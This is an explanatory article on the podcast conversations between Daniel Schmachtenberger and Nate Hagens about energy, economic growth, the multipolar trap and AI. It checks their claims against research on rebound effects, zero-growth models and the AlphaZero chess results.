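# Daniel Schmachtenberger and Nate Hagens on AI, energy and growth: their conversations on The Great Simplification

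## The two speakers and their shared account of energy and growth, to January 2022

*The Great Simplification* is a podcast about energy, the economy and the environment, hosted by the educator Nate Hagens. The title refers to the long decline Hagens expects in the complexity that cheap fossil energy made possible. Daniel Schmachtenberger, who works on catastrophic risk, first appeared on the podcast in January 2022, when it was five episodes old. Over the next two and a half years, the two men developed a shared account of why the world economy keeps growing, why that growth damages the living systems it depends on, and why artificial intelligence (AI) would probably speed up both.

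Hagens came to ecology from finance. He holds a master's degree in finance from the University of Chicago and a doctorate in natural resources from the University of Vermont, according to Resilience's author page, *Nate Hagens*. He directs the Institute for the Study of Energy and Our Future, a small educational non-profit, and has taught an honours course called Reality 101 at the University of Minnesota. In his doctoral thesis, he examined where to stop counting the energy that goes into a source when measuring the energy it gives back, a problem that recurs throughout his remarks on the show.

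Hagens introduced Schmachtenberger on The Great Simplification (2024) as a founding member of the Civilization Research Institute and of the Consilience Project, which publishes papers meant to improve public reasoning. As a boy, Schmachtenberger took up environmental, social justice and animal rights causes. He noticed that solving one problem often moved the harm somewhere else, and that many of the problems had the same drivers, chiefly bad economic incentives and failures of collective action. He calls the resulting picture the metacrisis. *The Psychological Drivers of the Metacrisis*, on his site Civilization Emerging, defines it as all the global crises taken together, plus the shared dynamics that generate catastrophic and existential risks.

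Mutual friends kept sending Hagens links to Schmachtenberger's talks. In his introduction to their first episode of The Great Simplification (2022), Hagens recalled that their first phone call lasted three hours. Around 2020 they spent five or six days together at a meeting in Washington, D.C. Hagens went there to talk about energy, money and technology, and Schmachtenberger to talk about existential risk and AI in particular. Neither had known the other's subject well, but Hagens said in the episode *Artificial Intelligence and the Superorganism* (2023) that they had since educated each other.

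Schmachtenberger's appearances on the show are:

- 26 January 2022, episode 5: *Bend Not Break Part 1: Energy Blindness*
- May 2022, episode 20: *Bend Not Break Part 2: Maximum Power & Hyper Agents*
- 10 August 2022, episode 31: *Bend not Break #3: Sensemaking, Uncertainty, and Purpose*
- October 2022, episode 42: *Bend not Break #4: Modeling the Drivers of the Metacrisis*
- 19 December 2022, episode 50: *Bend Not Break Part 5: Criteria and Categories for Response*
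- 17 May 2023, episode 71: *Artificial Intelligence and The Superorganism*
- June 2024, episode 126: *Moving from Naive to Authentic Progress*
- July 2024, episode 132: *Silicon Dreams and Carbon Nightmares*, on AI and the environment
- 28 July 2024, a panel with Nora Bateson, Rex Weyler and Vanessa Andreotti: *The Ecology of Communication*

The panel is the latest appearance credited to him on the show's site. The site's *Reality Roundtables* page lists later panels, up to March 2026, without his name, but several of its entries don't list any guests.

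### The superorganism

Hagens published his central argument in 2020 in the journal *Ecological Economics*, under the title *Economics for the Future – Beyond the Superorganism*. He explained it at length in Part 1, where the two switched roles and Schmachtenberger interviewed him, and summarized it in about three minutes at the start of the May 2023 episode.

The account begins with people seeking a financial surplus, whether as families, firms or nations. Their combined output is measured as gross domestic product (GDP), and producing it takes energy, materials and technology. Money is therefore a claim on energy, because spending it sets off a physical process somewhere. Nobody chooses the size of the economy, so the market sets it by default, and prices reflect almost none of growth's effects on oceans or climate. Hagens calls the result a superorganism, which is "compelled to grow".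 Unlike in a hive mind, individuals still make their own decisions, but the larger system constrains them much as a body constrains its cells.

Most of the energy comes from coal, oil and gas, which Hagens estimates people burn 10 million times faster than nature formed them. He compares the energy in a barrel of oil with a labourer's work. The barrel holds about 1,700 kilowatt-hours, and a person digging ditches manages about 0.6 in a working day. (He said "watt" on air, but only kilowatt-hours fit the calculation.) At that rate, a barrel equals about 2,800 working days, or eleven years at 250 days a year. Hagens says five years, presumably to allow for the energy that engines waste. The world uses the equivalent of 100 billion barrels of fossil fuel a year, so at five years a barrel, the fuel does the work of 500 billion people, compared with about 5 billion human workers.

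Buyers pay only the cost of extracting the fuel, plus a margin, for the work it does. Hagens complains that economics textbooks then credit the output to capital and human labour and leave out energy, an omission he calls energy blindness.

Hagens says that global GDP and energy use rose almost one for one before 1970, and that since then the economy has needed about 1% less energy per unit of output each year. He warns against reading too much into rich countries that seem to do better, because some of the energy they depend on is used abroad. The average American uses 57 barrels' worth of fossil fuel a year domestically and another 17 or so through goods from China, where the fuel is counted in China's statistics. This is a fair point and a good example of what he calls wide-boundary thinking, which means counting everything an activity affects, wherever it happens. The link between energy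 and GDP is real, but his description of it as "over 99%" tight applies only to a single year. A decline of 1% a year compounds to about 40% less energy per unit of output after fifty years (he says 50%).

### Does debt force growth?

Part of Hagens's explanation for why the system cannot stop growing at some comfortable size concerns banks. When a commercial bank makes a loan, it creates the money it lends but not the interest. If it lends 100 at 5%, the borrower will owe 105, though the loan created only 100, and the same is true of every loan. The missing money has to come from further lending, so the total amount of money must keep rising, and since money is a claim on energy, energy use must rise with it. Schmachtenberger accepted this step in Part 1, saying that the system needs more capital next year than this year simply because of interest.

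The weak point is that borrowers can earn back the interest they pay. The bank pays it out as wages and dividends, and its staff and shareholders spend it, so the same 100 can service a good deal of debt in a year. Whether an economy can keep doing this indefinitely depends on how much banks, firms and households save and invest, and economists have built models to find out.

They have reached different answers. *Stability of zero-growth economics analysed with a Minskyan model* (2017) reviews the dispute. Binswanger's 2009 model ruled out a desirable state of zero growth, but it relied on restrictive assumptions, including that firms' debt always grows at the same rate as the economy. In 2015, Jackson and Victor built a model with interest-bearing debt that could remain steady at zero growth and withstand some shocks. The 2017 paper's own model uses the ideas of the economist Hyman Minsky,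 who held that borrowing in good times leads to crises. In its zero-growth case, investment fluctuates but on average only replaces worn-out capital, and debt need not grow uncontrollably.

*Implications of zero-growth economics analysed with an agent-based model* (2025) simulated many interacting firms, banks and workers, with labour productivity growing at 2% a year in one scenario and at zero in the other. The zero-growth economy was viable with interest still being charged. Unemployment was lower and steadier than in the growth scenario, and wages made up a larger share of income. But inflation was higher, a few firms held more of the market, economic crises were more frequent, and firms were more likely to default during them.

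So interest alone does not make growth compulsory, and "requires" is too strong for what Hagens has shown. He also makes a narrower claim, that the economy must grow to pay off "the financial claims from the past", meaning debts that people took on because they expected growth. A model in which growth can stay at zero does not explain how a heavily indebted economy gets there, and it does not cover shrinkage, which Hagens forecasts.

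### Efficiency, rebound and backfire

Schmachtenberger and Hagens both think it is a mistake to hope that greater energy efficiency will offset continued growth, because of an effect that the nineteenth-century economist William Stanley Jevons described for steam engines. Better engines did more work per ton of coal, which made steam power cheap enough to use more widely, and coal consumption rose.

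Hagens explains the effect through buyers, who buy more of whatever has become cheaper or spend the savings on something else that took energy to make. Schmachtenberger adds that cheaper energy also lets producers profit from whole industries that were unprofitable before. When he described the idea of living equally well on less, he added, "except that's never what happens". Hagens said it would happen "if the scale was capped".

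Economists distinguish rebound from backfire, and Hagens illustrated the difference on The Great Simplification (2024) with a technology that becomes 10% more efficient. If people respond by using 6% or 7% more, that is rebound. If they use 15% or 16% more, that is backfire, which is the Jevons paradox proper. For a country that uses 100 units of energy, the improvement should cut its use to 90. Six units of extra use would bring the total to 96, which is still a saving, while fifteen would bring it to 105, which is more than before. Rebound is usually measured as the extra use as a share of the expected saving, so these are rebounds of 60% and 150%, and anything above 100% is backfire.

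As evidence for backfire, Hagens has said on at least two episodes that energy efficiency has improved by 36% since 1990 while energy use has risen by 63%. (The show notes to the July 2024 episode give 1996 as the starting year, but he said 1990 both times.) Simple arithmetic shows that these figures cannot establish backfire.

If efficiency means output per unit of energy, then output grew by a factor of 1.36 × 1.63, or about 2.2. Suppose there was no rebound, and the economy would have grown that much anyway for other reasons, such as more people and more capital. Energy use would then have risen 122% without the efficiency gains and 63% with them. The 63% rise Hagens reports is therefore consistent with efficiency having saved all the energy it was expected to save.

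The same figures imply backfire only if we assume that the efficiency gains themselves caused much of the growth. The table shows the rebound implied by different guesses about what would have happened without those gains. The actual rise in energy use is 63% in every row.

| Rise in energy use since 1990 had efficiency stood still | Rebound |
|---|---|
| 122% | 0% |
| 82% | 60% |
| 63% | 100% |
| 40% | 162% (backfire) |

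The outcome depends on the left-hand column, which researchers cannot observe and have to estimate. They mostly use computable general equilibrium models, which simulate how prices and production across a whole economy adjust to a change. Brockway, Sorrell and colleagues (2021), in *Energy efficiency and economy-wide rebound effects*, reviewed this work and concluded that rebound may cancel more than half of the expected savings. In slides on the review, Brockway and Sorrell (2021) put the average at 58% across 21 studies of this type and at 71% across 12 studies that used other methods. One group within those 12 averaged 104%, just above the 100% threshold for backfire.

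Individual estimates vary widely. *The economy-wide rebound effect and U.S. business cycles* (2025) cites a long-run figure of about 38% for innovations in the oil industry and one of 87% for Spain. Some researchers defend backfire as the general rule. Tim Garrett, whose chart of GDP against carbon dioxide Hagens cites in Part 1, argued in *Rebound, Backfire, and the Jevons Paradox* (2014) that rising efficiency drives the growth in world energy use.

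On the balance of these studies, efficiency saves much less energy than expected, but it does save some. At 60% rebound, 40% of the expected saving remains, so "never" is far too strong. Rebound is still a problem for anyone who plans around efficiency, because Brockway and colleagues found that the big global energy models leave out many of the mechanisms behind it and so may underestimate future demand.

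Hagens could make his practical point without backfire. By his own figures, the economy grew by about 2.5% a year while efficiency improved by about 1%, and energy use rises under those conditions whatever the size of the rebound. But he does need backfire for the stronger claim that improving efficiency makes matters worse, which he and Schmachtenberger later rely on when they discuss AI.

### Renewables, prices and the multipolar trap

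Hagens sees a similar difficulty with solar and wind power. He favours building them but doubts that they can run an economy of the present size. He calls them "rebuildable" rather than renewable, because panels and turbines wear out after twenty years or so. His main argument uses energy return, the energy a source yields over its life divided by the energy spent on building and running it. He grants an optimistic ratio of 12 to 1 for wind and solar, better than the 8 to 1 he gives for coal. Once he includes the energy needed to cover windless and sunless hours, he gets 4 to 1, or perhaps 6 to 1 if people overbuild and use the surplus. He says an economy like ours could not function at 4 to 1. His case depends on that threshold, but he doesn't explain in the conversation how he derived it. He also notes that electricity supplied only about a fifth of the energy the world used, and that ships,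 heavy machinery and heating are harder to convert.

As long as growth is the goal, he expects new energy sources to add to the old ones rather than replace them. The world burns more wood today than it did 150 years ago, before coal and oil became the dominant fuels.

Hagens's preferred way to change the goal is through prices. Mining and burning fuel impose costs on other people and on the future that aren't included in the price, which economists call externalities. He cites a paper that put the full cost of coal power at 18 to 20 cents a kilowatt-hour when customers paid about four. He thinks no industry would be profitable if every price included such costs. He would like governments to tax non-renewable inputs instead of labour. A worker on $50,000 would keep all of it, and a $500 phone might cost $2,000 or $3,000.

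Schmachtenberger immediately saw that a country that adopts such a tax alone makes its own extraction more expensive. It then loses economic ground, and eventually military ground, to countries that don't adopt the tax, so no country goes first. In the May 2023 episode he described the same problem for a business. If a firm paid the full cost of its copper, including replacing it through recycling and keeping pollution out of the environment, it would price itself out of the market. Its share would go to rivals that still paid only the cost of extraction and a thin margin. Firms could therefore pay the full cost only if all of them did.

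This is a multipolar trap, in which each competitor must do what harms everyone because whoever abstains loses. People often call the force that seems to be at work "Moloch". The trap is a stronger explanation for the superorganism's growth than bank interest, because a firm or state free of debt would still have to keep up with its rivals. The pressure to grow would therefore survive even if the zero-growth modellers are entirely right about money. In principle, the remedy is a rule that binds all the competitors, so that none is penalised for good behaviour. Such a rule did come for leaded petrol, Schmachtenberger's own example, but only after decades of damage.

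The series title comes from the choice the two men think this leaves. In the "bend" scenario, societies plan for a smaller economy and measure success by well-being and community. In the "break" scenario, the economy shrinks anyway, with no plans in place, and supply chains fail or countries fight over what is left. Hagens said that "we are not going to voluntarily degrow". He was working with the former congressman Dick Gephardt on what he called advance policy, meaning plans that no government could pass now but might use in a crisis. Near the end of Part 1, Schmachtenberger asked him how the major powers could ever agree to bend together when the first to do so would lose out. Hagens replied that he knew the problems and constraints very well but was "not as fluent in the answers".

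## The "Bend Not Break" series, May to December 2022

Hagens estimated that humanity was using energy at a rate of about 19 terawatts in 2022, enough to power 190 billion hundred-watt bulbs continuously. In Part 2 of the series on The Great Simplification, he guessed that a sustainable level would be closer to 10 terawatts, perhaps 5 or perhaps 12, and added that nobody really knows. The series title refers to the question of whether a society could cut its energy use by that much without falling apart.

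Schmachtenberger defined the title more exactly in Part 4. Societies bend if the major powers see where the present course leads and each agrees to limit itself because the others will too. He thought an agreement between the United States and China could be enough to get everyone else to follow. It would have to be voluntary, because nobody can police countries that have nuclear weapons or control parts of the supply chain that everyone needs.

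The two men planned three episodes but recorded five. In *Sensemaking, Uncertainty, and Purpose*, Hagens cheerfully blamed the extra length on their habit of getting distracted.

### Part 2: maximum power and the plough

Hagens defined the maximum power principle as the tendency of organisms and ecosystems to organise themselves so as to get at available energy. Power is energy per unit of time, so the speed of access matters as well as the size of the store. Other animals use only the energy that passes through their bodies. A person eats about 2,000 kilocalories a day, and the average American uses another 200,000 outside the body. (The 57 barrels a year that Hagens gave in Part 1 work out at about 230,000, so his figures agree.)

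Schmachtenberger extended this to cultures, arguing that if one group leaves an energy source alone, another will use it, and the second group's population, weapons and beliefs will spread. His example was the ox-drawn plough. He imagined animist hunters, who believe animals have spirits. They took only the buffalo they needed, spared the pregnant ones and left the herd alone after a hard season. Then neighbours with ploughs moved in, grew far more food per person and killed all the buffalo they could. Sparing an animal no longer saved it, because the hunter had "the ability to kill it, but not the ability to protect it", and so had to race to kill it first. Schmachtenberger calls a technology like the plough "obligate", because groups that refuse it don't survive.

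He then argued that the plough changed what people believed. Nobody can castrate an ox, yoke it and beat it all day while honouring its spirit, he said, so animism died out almost everywhere the plough arrived. He also traced male-dominated households and religions to the plough, since ploughing took upper-body strength and displaced the gathering and gardening that women had done. Hagens had never heard any of this and said it made him emotional.

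Tools do shape values, but much less uniformly than Schmachtenberger suggested. His claim about women has decent evidence behind it. *On the Origins of Gender Roles* (Alesina, Giuliano and Nunn, 2013) found that people whose ancestors used the plough hold less equal views of women today. His claim about animism is shakier. Rice farmers in north-eastern Thailand traditionally held a ceremony after the ploughing season to call back the buffalo's soul and ask its pardon. He also attributed class hierarchy to the plough, but the Aztecs and Incas built empires with steep class hierarchies even though they had no draught animals to pull one.

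### Is maximum power a law?

Hagens mentioned that the principle is sometimes called the fourth law of thermodynamics, though it has no such standing in physics. The idea goes back to a 1922 paper by Alfred Lotka, who argued that natural selection tends to increase the total flow of energy through living things as long as some available energy remains unused. The ecologist Howard Odum later generalised it. Lotka's condition matters here because Hagens expects the surplus to run down, and a principle about how life expands into unused energy is little help in predicting who does best when there is less energy available.

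The principle favours whoever gets the most useful power, not whoever burns energy fastest. Odum and Richard Pinkerton illustrated this in 1955 with a falling weight that lifts another over a pulley. If the two weights are nearly equal, the machine wastes little energy but barely moves. If the lifted weight is tiny, it shoots up and hardly any useful work gets done. Useful power peaks somewhere in between.

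Hagens cited Kleiber's law, which relates an animal's metabolic rate to its body size, in support of the principle. He gave the exponent as two-thirds, but Kleiber's figure was three-quarters. With either exponent, the law doesn't show that the competitor that uses more energy wins.

Work on microbes is closer to the question. Some cells turn sugar into usable energy quickly but wastefully, while others work slowly and get more from each molecule. *Cooperation and competition in the evolution of ATP-producing pathways* (Pfeiffer, Schuster and Bonhoeffer, 2001) models the competition between them. The wasteful cells won when all the cells shared one supply, but thrifty cells could win when cells lived in separate clusters, because the sugar they left went mostly to other thrifty cells. So whether restraint loses depends on who else can reach the resource, which is a matter of competition and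 boundaries more than energy.

Schmachtenberger also made a version of this claim about markets, saying that people will exploit any source that returns more energy than it takes, even if it takes most of a barrel of oil to get the next one. Hagens objected that this might hold for oil, because oil is so useful, but not for corn ethanol. But American refiners blend huge amounts of corn ethanol into petrol, largely because federal law requires it. Price and law decide whether such fuels are used, and energy return is only one influence on price and law.

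### Hyper agents

Schmachtenberger says the same contest goes on between individuals. He calls someone who uses power to gain more power a "hyper agent", and thinks a very small number of highly capable hyper agents have shaped history far more than other people. Money is their most flexible tool because it converts quickly into almost anything else, but it isn't their only one. Henry Kissinger, for example, had influence far beyond his personal wealth. A hyper agent who spends money on protecting a forest falls behind a rival who sells the timber. Each can also tell himself he would be the best person to have in charge.

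Hyper agents make use of people with quite different motives. Schmachtenberger suggested that Constantine made more Christians than Jesus did, and that governments turned Einstein's curiosity about the universe into a bomb. All the examples are people who succeeded, and he offered no way of telling how much would have happened without them. Hagens said, incorrectly, that 8% of men alive today carry Genghis Khan's Y chromosome. The 2003 genetic study behind that figure found the lineage in about 8% of men across a large region of Asia, or 0.5% of men worldwide, and its link to Genghis Khan is an inference.

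Hagens asked whether hyper agents drive the superorganism or are driven by it. Schmachtenberger said both. He thought the people who could turn things around would need wide sympathies, strategic intelligence and a strong will, and that people with only two of the three would fail. The activists he knew as a child cared deeply and took risks, but they handcuffed themselves to things while the industries they opposed had money and political influence. Many academics cared and understood but felt unable to act. The people in charge had strategy and will but cared about too little. He conceded that someone with all three qualities could still lose to a rival who wanted only power, and left that problem for a later episode.

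### Part 3: certainty and despair

Hagens planned to use Part 3 to compare his account of the world economy with Schmachtenberger's, but they spent most of it on why people resist such accounts and how to live with them.

Certainty is pleasant, which is part of the trouble. Schmachtenberger compared the temptation to the experiment in which a child can eat one marshmallow now or wait and get two. A person who takes a side on vaccines or climate without reading the evidence immediately gets a feeling of belonging, safety and superiority. Working the question out properly brings none of these for a long time. Schmachtenberger thinks most people could learn to tolerate uncertainty, and that democracy depends on their doing so, because otherwise the case for rule by a small elite gets stronger.

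He had more sympathy for another kind of resistance. Someone who fears the police every day, or has seen orangutans burn as loggers clear an Indonesian forest, may find talk of underlying causes academic or even insulting. Climate campaigners who have watched decades of effort fall short don't want attention to shift to anything else. Schmachtenberger called his own distance from these harms a privilege. He said the campaigners might be right, and suggested that people like him and Hagens ask what would help others with the issues they already work on.

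His warning about certainty came from experience. From age 12 to 15, he was homeschooled and spent his time studying species extinction, soil erosion and similar trends. He projected them forward, concluded that humanity would soon destroy itself, and began thinking about technological ways to reduce the population. An image from the designer Buckminster Fuller changed his mind. A bird embryo eats a fixed supply of food and fills its shell with waste, so anyone who extended those trends would predict its death, but it hatches when the food runs out. Schmachtenberger realised that he had left out such sudden changes from his forecast, and that his certainty had made terrible acts seem justified.

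The egg analogy is comforting, but it's weak evidence about humanity. (Schmachtenberger also got the egg backwards: the yolk is mainly food, and the embryo grows from a small disc on its surface.) Eggs hold the right amount of food because natural selection eliminated lineages whose eggs did not, and humanity has not been through a comparable process. Schmachtenberger did say that births can go wrong, and his more modest point that extending a trend line doesn't settle what will happen still stands.

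Hagens had expected attacks from economists and technologists, but most of his critics wrote to tell him he was too optimistic. Schmachtenberger thought many of them wanted company in their grief before anyone offered them hope. He described a progression from naive optimism to cynicism and then to a "post-tragic" attitude, in which people work to protect life whether or not they expect to succeed. This advice about how to live gives little help in choosing between policies. His distrust of premature certainty is more useful, and it applies equally to the claim that restraint always loses.

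### Part 4: how technology tightens the trap

In Part 4, recorded on 3 October 2022, Schmachtenberger gave his own history of the superorganism. In nature, predators and prey improve together. If a mutation makes lions slightly faster, they catch the slower gazelles, and the faster gazelles survive to breed. Humans escaped this balance because a person can design a better spear without waiting for a mutation, while the prey still has to evolve. Hunters could therefore exhaust the prey in one place and move on to the next.

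He sorted the early inventions into three kinds. Stone tools gave people control over materials, fire over energy, and language over information. Each makes the others more valuable. It takes energy to move and shape materials, machines made of those materials to capture energy, and knowledge to do either well. This is why he doubts that software can free economic growth from its dependence on energy and materials. Software may need less of both per dollar, but if it serves industry, it makes extraction cheaper, which can lead to more extraction (the rebound effect). If it serves people directly, it competes for their limited attention.

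Hagens, like the economist John Gowdy, dates the superorganism to about 10,000 years ago, when farmers began to pursue a surplus. Schmachtenberger traces it back some two million years, to the first deliberate toolmakers. If it began with farming, people lived without the drive for growth for most of their history, and a different economy might do without it again. Schmachtenberger's account places the problem much closer to human nature. He concluded that a species able to ruin the biosphere has to look after it on purpose, which no other animal needs to do.

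New technology makes the multipolar trap worse in several ways. The benefit of an invention is easy to measure, often by a single number, while its harms appear later and where nobody is looking for them. A company that studies those harms properly loses the market to one that doesn't. Developers who think they are more ethical than their rivals have an extra reason to cut corners, because they want to steer the field themselves. Once someone publishes a method, people with worse intentions and no ethics board can use it too.

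Hagens wondered whether a country that had to simplify first, while the rest of the world economy still worked, might be more resilient in 20 to 40 years. Schmachtenberger replied that rivals would get ahead in the meantime. Cuba and North Korea provide a rough test of the idea, because both lost subsidised Soviet oil around 1991. Cuba's economy shrank by about a third and people went hungry, but the state kept health care running and there was no mass famine. North Korea had a famine that killed at least hundreds of thousands of people. So a society can contract sharply without collapsing. But Cuba gained no obvious advantage by going first, and neither government chose to contract.

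Schmachtenberger said that within a country, the state can break a trap by force, for example by declaring a national park and arresting anyone who logs there. Nothing similar exists between countries. A world body strong enough to restrain them might do more harm than the problems it was meant to solve, because nobody could restrain it. Even if it began well, the wrong people could capture it later. He wants global governance, possibly decentralised, without a world government. He calls a future that avoids both catastrophe and oppression the "third attractor".

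### Commons and the ozone layer

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom collected cases in which people did limit their use of shared resources. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), she described the Swiss village of Törbel, where a rule from 1517 forbade anyone to send more cows to the shared summer pasture than he could feed through the winter. Neighbours could count the cows, and a local official fined cheats and kept half the money. The system lasted for centuries. Ostrom found other long-lived examples in Spanish irrigation districts and Japanese village commons. They generally had clear boundaries, and the users helped make the rules and watched one another. The commons she studied that failed usually lacked several of these features.

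Schmachtenberger came close to this in Part 2, without naming Ostrom. He said that people can solve such problems "on small scales" if they can see who breaks an agreement and can enforce it. Ostrom's villagers did much of their own policing, so a state with a monopoly of force is not the only remedy, though his national park example might suggest it is.

He could answer that no army wanted Törbel's pasture. Tokugawa Japan supports both sides of the argument. Restraint worked there during more than two centuries of near isolation, when rulers and villages restricted felling and restored much of the country's forest. Then, in 1853, coal-powered American warships arrived and forced the country to open up.

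The Montreal Protocol of 1987 is a harder case for Schmachtenberger because it worked between rival states without a world police force. It phased out the chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) that were destroying the ozone layer. Countries that joined agreed to restrict trade in these chemicals with those that didn't, so staying out became costly. Poorer countries got extra time and a fund to help them pay for the change. Every country eventually joined, and together they have eliminated about 99% of the controlled chemicals. When scientists noticed in 2018 that emissions of one CFC were rising again, they traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions soon fell.

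Schmachtenberger brought up this example himself in Part 4 and replied that CFCs belonged to a small part of the economy: "You really only had to change an industry." Every business and every army needs energy, so everyone with power has a reason to resist limits on fossil fuels. This is a good answer on scale, but he understated the achievement, since CFCs were also in refrigerators, air conditioners, foams and the solvents used to clean electronics, and the United States had banned most aerosol uses in 1978, nine years before the treaty. He also didn't discuss the trade rules, which matter most for his argument because they made it costly to stay out of the treaty.

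Carbon taxes show how much a country can do alone. Sweden has had one since 1991, at one of the highest rates in the world, and its economy has kept growing. But for years Sweden charged industry a much lower rate because it feared foreign competition, as Schmachtenberger would predict.

Restraint tends to lose when outsiders can take whatever one group leaves and use the gain to build coercive power. Those conditions have held through much of history, and they may hold for the use of fossil fuels. But people have changed them repeatedly, once on a global scale, so this isn't a general law.

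### Part 5: the grid of responses

The last episode, *Bend Not Break #5*, was about what to do. Schmachtenberger had already set out much of what he wants from a good response. It should account for more than the immediate problem, so that it doesn't move the harm elsewhere, and those who adopt it mustn't lose out to those who don't. It also has to be enforceable without creating a power that nobody can check. In this episode, the two also discussed the unexpected side effects of smartphones and the precautionary principle, which calls for care when serious harm is possible but unproven. Hagens described personal development as a "never ending but necessary challenge".

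They sorted responses into a grid. The rows are triage, which prevents an imminent disaster and gains time; transition, which improves existing institutions; and long-term work, which redesigns them. The columns come from the anthropologist Marvin Harris. They are infrastructure, the technology that meets physical needs; social structure, which is law, government and economic institutions; and superstructure, which is values and beliefs.

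When Schmachtenberger introduced the grid in Part 4, he gave examples for each time frame, almost all of them about law and government. The other entries below are aims he mentioned elsewhere in Parts 3 and 4, placed in the cells they fit best. A dash marks a cell with no clear example in those episodes.

| | Infrastructure | Social structure | Superstructure |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Triage** | – | New laws, or changing the minds of people in key positions, to prevent a particular catastrophe | – |
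| **Transition** | – | Ranked-choice voting, public campaign finance, company law that lets directors put a mission before maximum profit | Buying habits that change what carries status |
| **Long term** | An economy that reuses its materials and runs on regenerative energy | Networks of city-states in place of nations, and regulation that keeps up with technology | Treating water and other life as sacred |

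In Part 2, Hagens had proposed a different second dimension, sorting responses by scale from global and national down to communities and individuals. He expected Schmachtenberger to be less interested in the smaller scales. In *The Taxonomy of Survival*, Norgaard suggests adding a fourth column for the natural environment, which has no separate place in the original grid.

The grid helpfully shows that a voting reform and a change in values work at different speeds, but not which responses would get countries out of the multipolar trap. Ranked-choice voting might well improve American politics, but it wouldn't directly reduce rivalry with China, and the long-term ideas mostly assume that the rivalry has already eased. A reader commenting on Hagens's summary also questioned whether plans for digital democracy and AI in health care make sense if oil and some metals are going to be scarce. Schmachtenberger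 wanted to redesign government with the latest technology, while Hagens expected society to have much less energy to run that technology.

Hagens has kept working on the framework. Resilience's *What to Do as the World Falls Apart* (2026) outlines a version with six areas of work, including poverty, ecological defence and civic resilience. This version has three overlapping phases: the present period, when people can still build; a time of triage and "bend not break"; and a stable state to aim for.

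### AI in 2022

AI came up often in the series, but never as its main subject. In Part 2, Schmachtenberger used AI weapons as an example of an arms race in which every advanced country would build them because it couldn't trust the others not to. He also spoke warmly of the Earth Species Project, which was using AI to try to translate animal communication. In Part 3, he mentioned the AI that social media companies use to hold people's attention. In Part 4, he noted that AI for protein folding might help cure cancer but also help someone make a bioweapon.

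Hagens mostly thought of AI in terms of the economy. In Part 4, he suggested it might raise productivity enough to pay off existing debts and postpone the reckoning he expected. Schmachtenberger had made a related point in Part 2, extending the Jevons paradox from energy to computing in general.

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, less than three weeks before Part 5 came out. When the two men next recorded an episode together, in 2023, they put the series aside to talk about AI. Schmachtenberger said this was because AI was getting so much public attention.

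## Artificial intelligence and the superorganism, May 2023

Hagens began episode 71 of The Great Simplification, released on 17 May 2023, by saying he worried that AI would make people lose track of what is true, eliminate many jobs and speed up the superorganism. Schmachtenberger wanted to discuss human intelligence first, because he expected AI to amplify whatever people already do with their own intelligence. Forty minutes in, Hagens wondered aloud whether they would get to AI at all, and they reached it more than an hour later.

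### Intelligence, wisdom and progress

Schmachtenberger defined intelligence as the ability to achieve goals. By that definition a termite colony has some intelligence, and so does a chimpanzee trying out sticks to get larvae from a hole. Humans differ in that they keep inventing, whereas beavers build dams much as they did 10,000 years ago.

Most human goals are narrow, meaning they concern certain people over a certain period and their success is measurable. Schmachtenberger imagined a United Nations body whose budget depends on how many hungry people it feeds. Without malice on anyone's part, it would favour fertilisers and pesticides even if they ruin topsoil, kill pollinators and create dead zones in the sea.

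He uses "wisdom" to mean attending to what a goal leaves out, which always involves restraint. He doesn't think a longer list of measures can replace it. GDP rises with war and addiction, so a planner might add measures of inequality, carbon and a hundred other things, but a powerful optimiser could still raise the total by damaging something not on the list.

He applied the same test to progress. He thinks it is naive to count what technology and markets have improved and ignore the harms. Hagens added that this view also ignores the one-off supply of fossil fuels and minerals the improvements depended on. Schmachtenberger thinks rejecting technology is naive too, because people who reject it lose power to people who don't. He said China's takeover of Tibet didn't prove that Tibetans had led less fulfilling lives. Hagens is a mild pessimist, while Schmachtenberger called himself a techno-optimist,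 but only if something other than the superorganism builds the technology.

They returned to the subject in June 2024, when Schmachtenberger contrasted naive progress with "authentic" progress. The Consilience Project's *Development in Progress* (2024), which he helped write, counts a change as progress only if it deals with its externalities "as far as reasonably possible". Leaded petrol fails this test. The chemist Thomas Midgley used it to cure engine knocking in 1921, and the last country to ban it for cars did so only in 2021.

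The paper's main case study, artificial fertiliser, is harder to judge. Roughly half the world's people eat food grown with it. Its makers never dealt with the dead zones, so it fails the condition as well, yet hardly anyone would want to undo it. Deciding whether fertiliser made the world better means weighing its benefits against its harms, and the condition offers no way to do that.

### Rules that stop a race

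Schmachtenberger repeated his example of the plough, which becomes compulsory once some groups use it to outgrow the rest. Hagens asked whether wise groups must therefore always lose. Schmachtenberger said they could survive if a law bound everyone, and gave the Sabbath as his example. Without it, some people would work seven days a week and get ahead, and the others would have to copy them until nobody had time for their children or for reflection. Banning work on that day prevents this and gives people time to ask whether their goals are any good.

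Hagens admitted that when he was younger he teased Jewish friends for keeping the Sabbath, and said the practice now sounded wise. Schmachtenberger replied with Chesterton's fence, the principle that nobody should take down a fence before finding out why someone put it up.

He got some details wrong. The death penalty for breaking the Sabbath is in Exodus, not Leviticus, and the traditional list of forbidden kinds of work has 39 entries, not "27 or 29". A bigger problem is that the rule bound only the people who accepted it. According to the First Book of Maccabees, Seleucid soldiers attacked a group of Jews on the Sabbath in the 160s BC. The Jews refused to fight, and about a thousand died. Other Jews then decided to defend themselves if attacked on the Sabbath. The rule worked inside the community but had to give way when outsiders attacked. Schmachtenberger sees the same problem in agreements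 between countries.

He offered more examples of restraint on The Great Simplification in 2024. When peoples of the Pacific Northwest developed better hooks and longer lines, he said, their rules required them to spend less time fishing rather than catch more. Hagens called this an "anti Jevons paradox rule". Some peoples in the region did limit their catch. The Yurok of northern California took down their great salmon weir at Kepel after about ten days, which let fish reach people upstream.

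The potlatch is a poorer example. Schmachtenberger described these feasts as a way of getting rid of surplus before it attracted an attack. But hosts also gave away and destroyed goods to outrank their rivals, and several of these societies raided their neighbours for slaves. Their restraint in fishing for salmon did not stop them from competing fiercely for status.

### Chess, ChatGPT and OpenAI

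Schmachtenberger used a chess program from Google to show how far a machine can surpass people at a narrow goal. He said it had played itself a trillion times in three hours and then beaten Stockfish, the leading conventional program, by roughly 38 to nothing, with some draws.

The program was AlphaZero, and he had the gist right. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, gave it only the rules, and it overtook Stockfish after four hours of training. In their 100-game match it won 28, drew 72 and lost none. The whole training run used 700,000 batches of 4,096 positions, about 2.9 billion in all, which suggests tens of millions of games, far fewer than a trillion. Playing them that quickly took 5,000 specialised processors.

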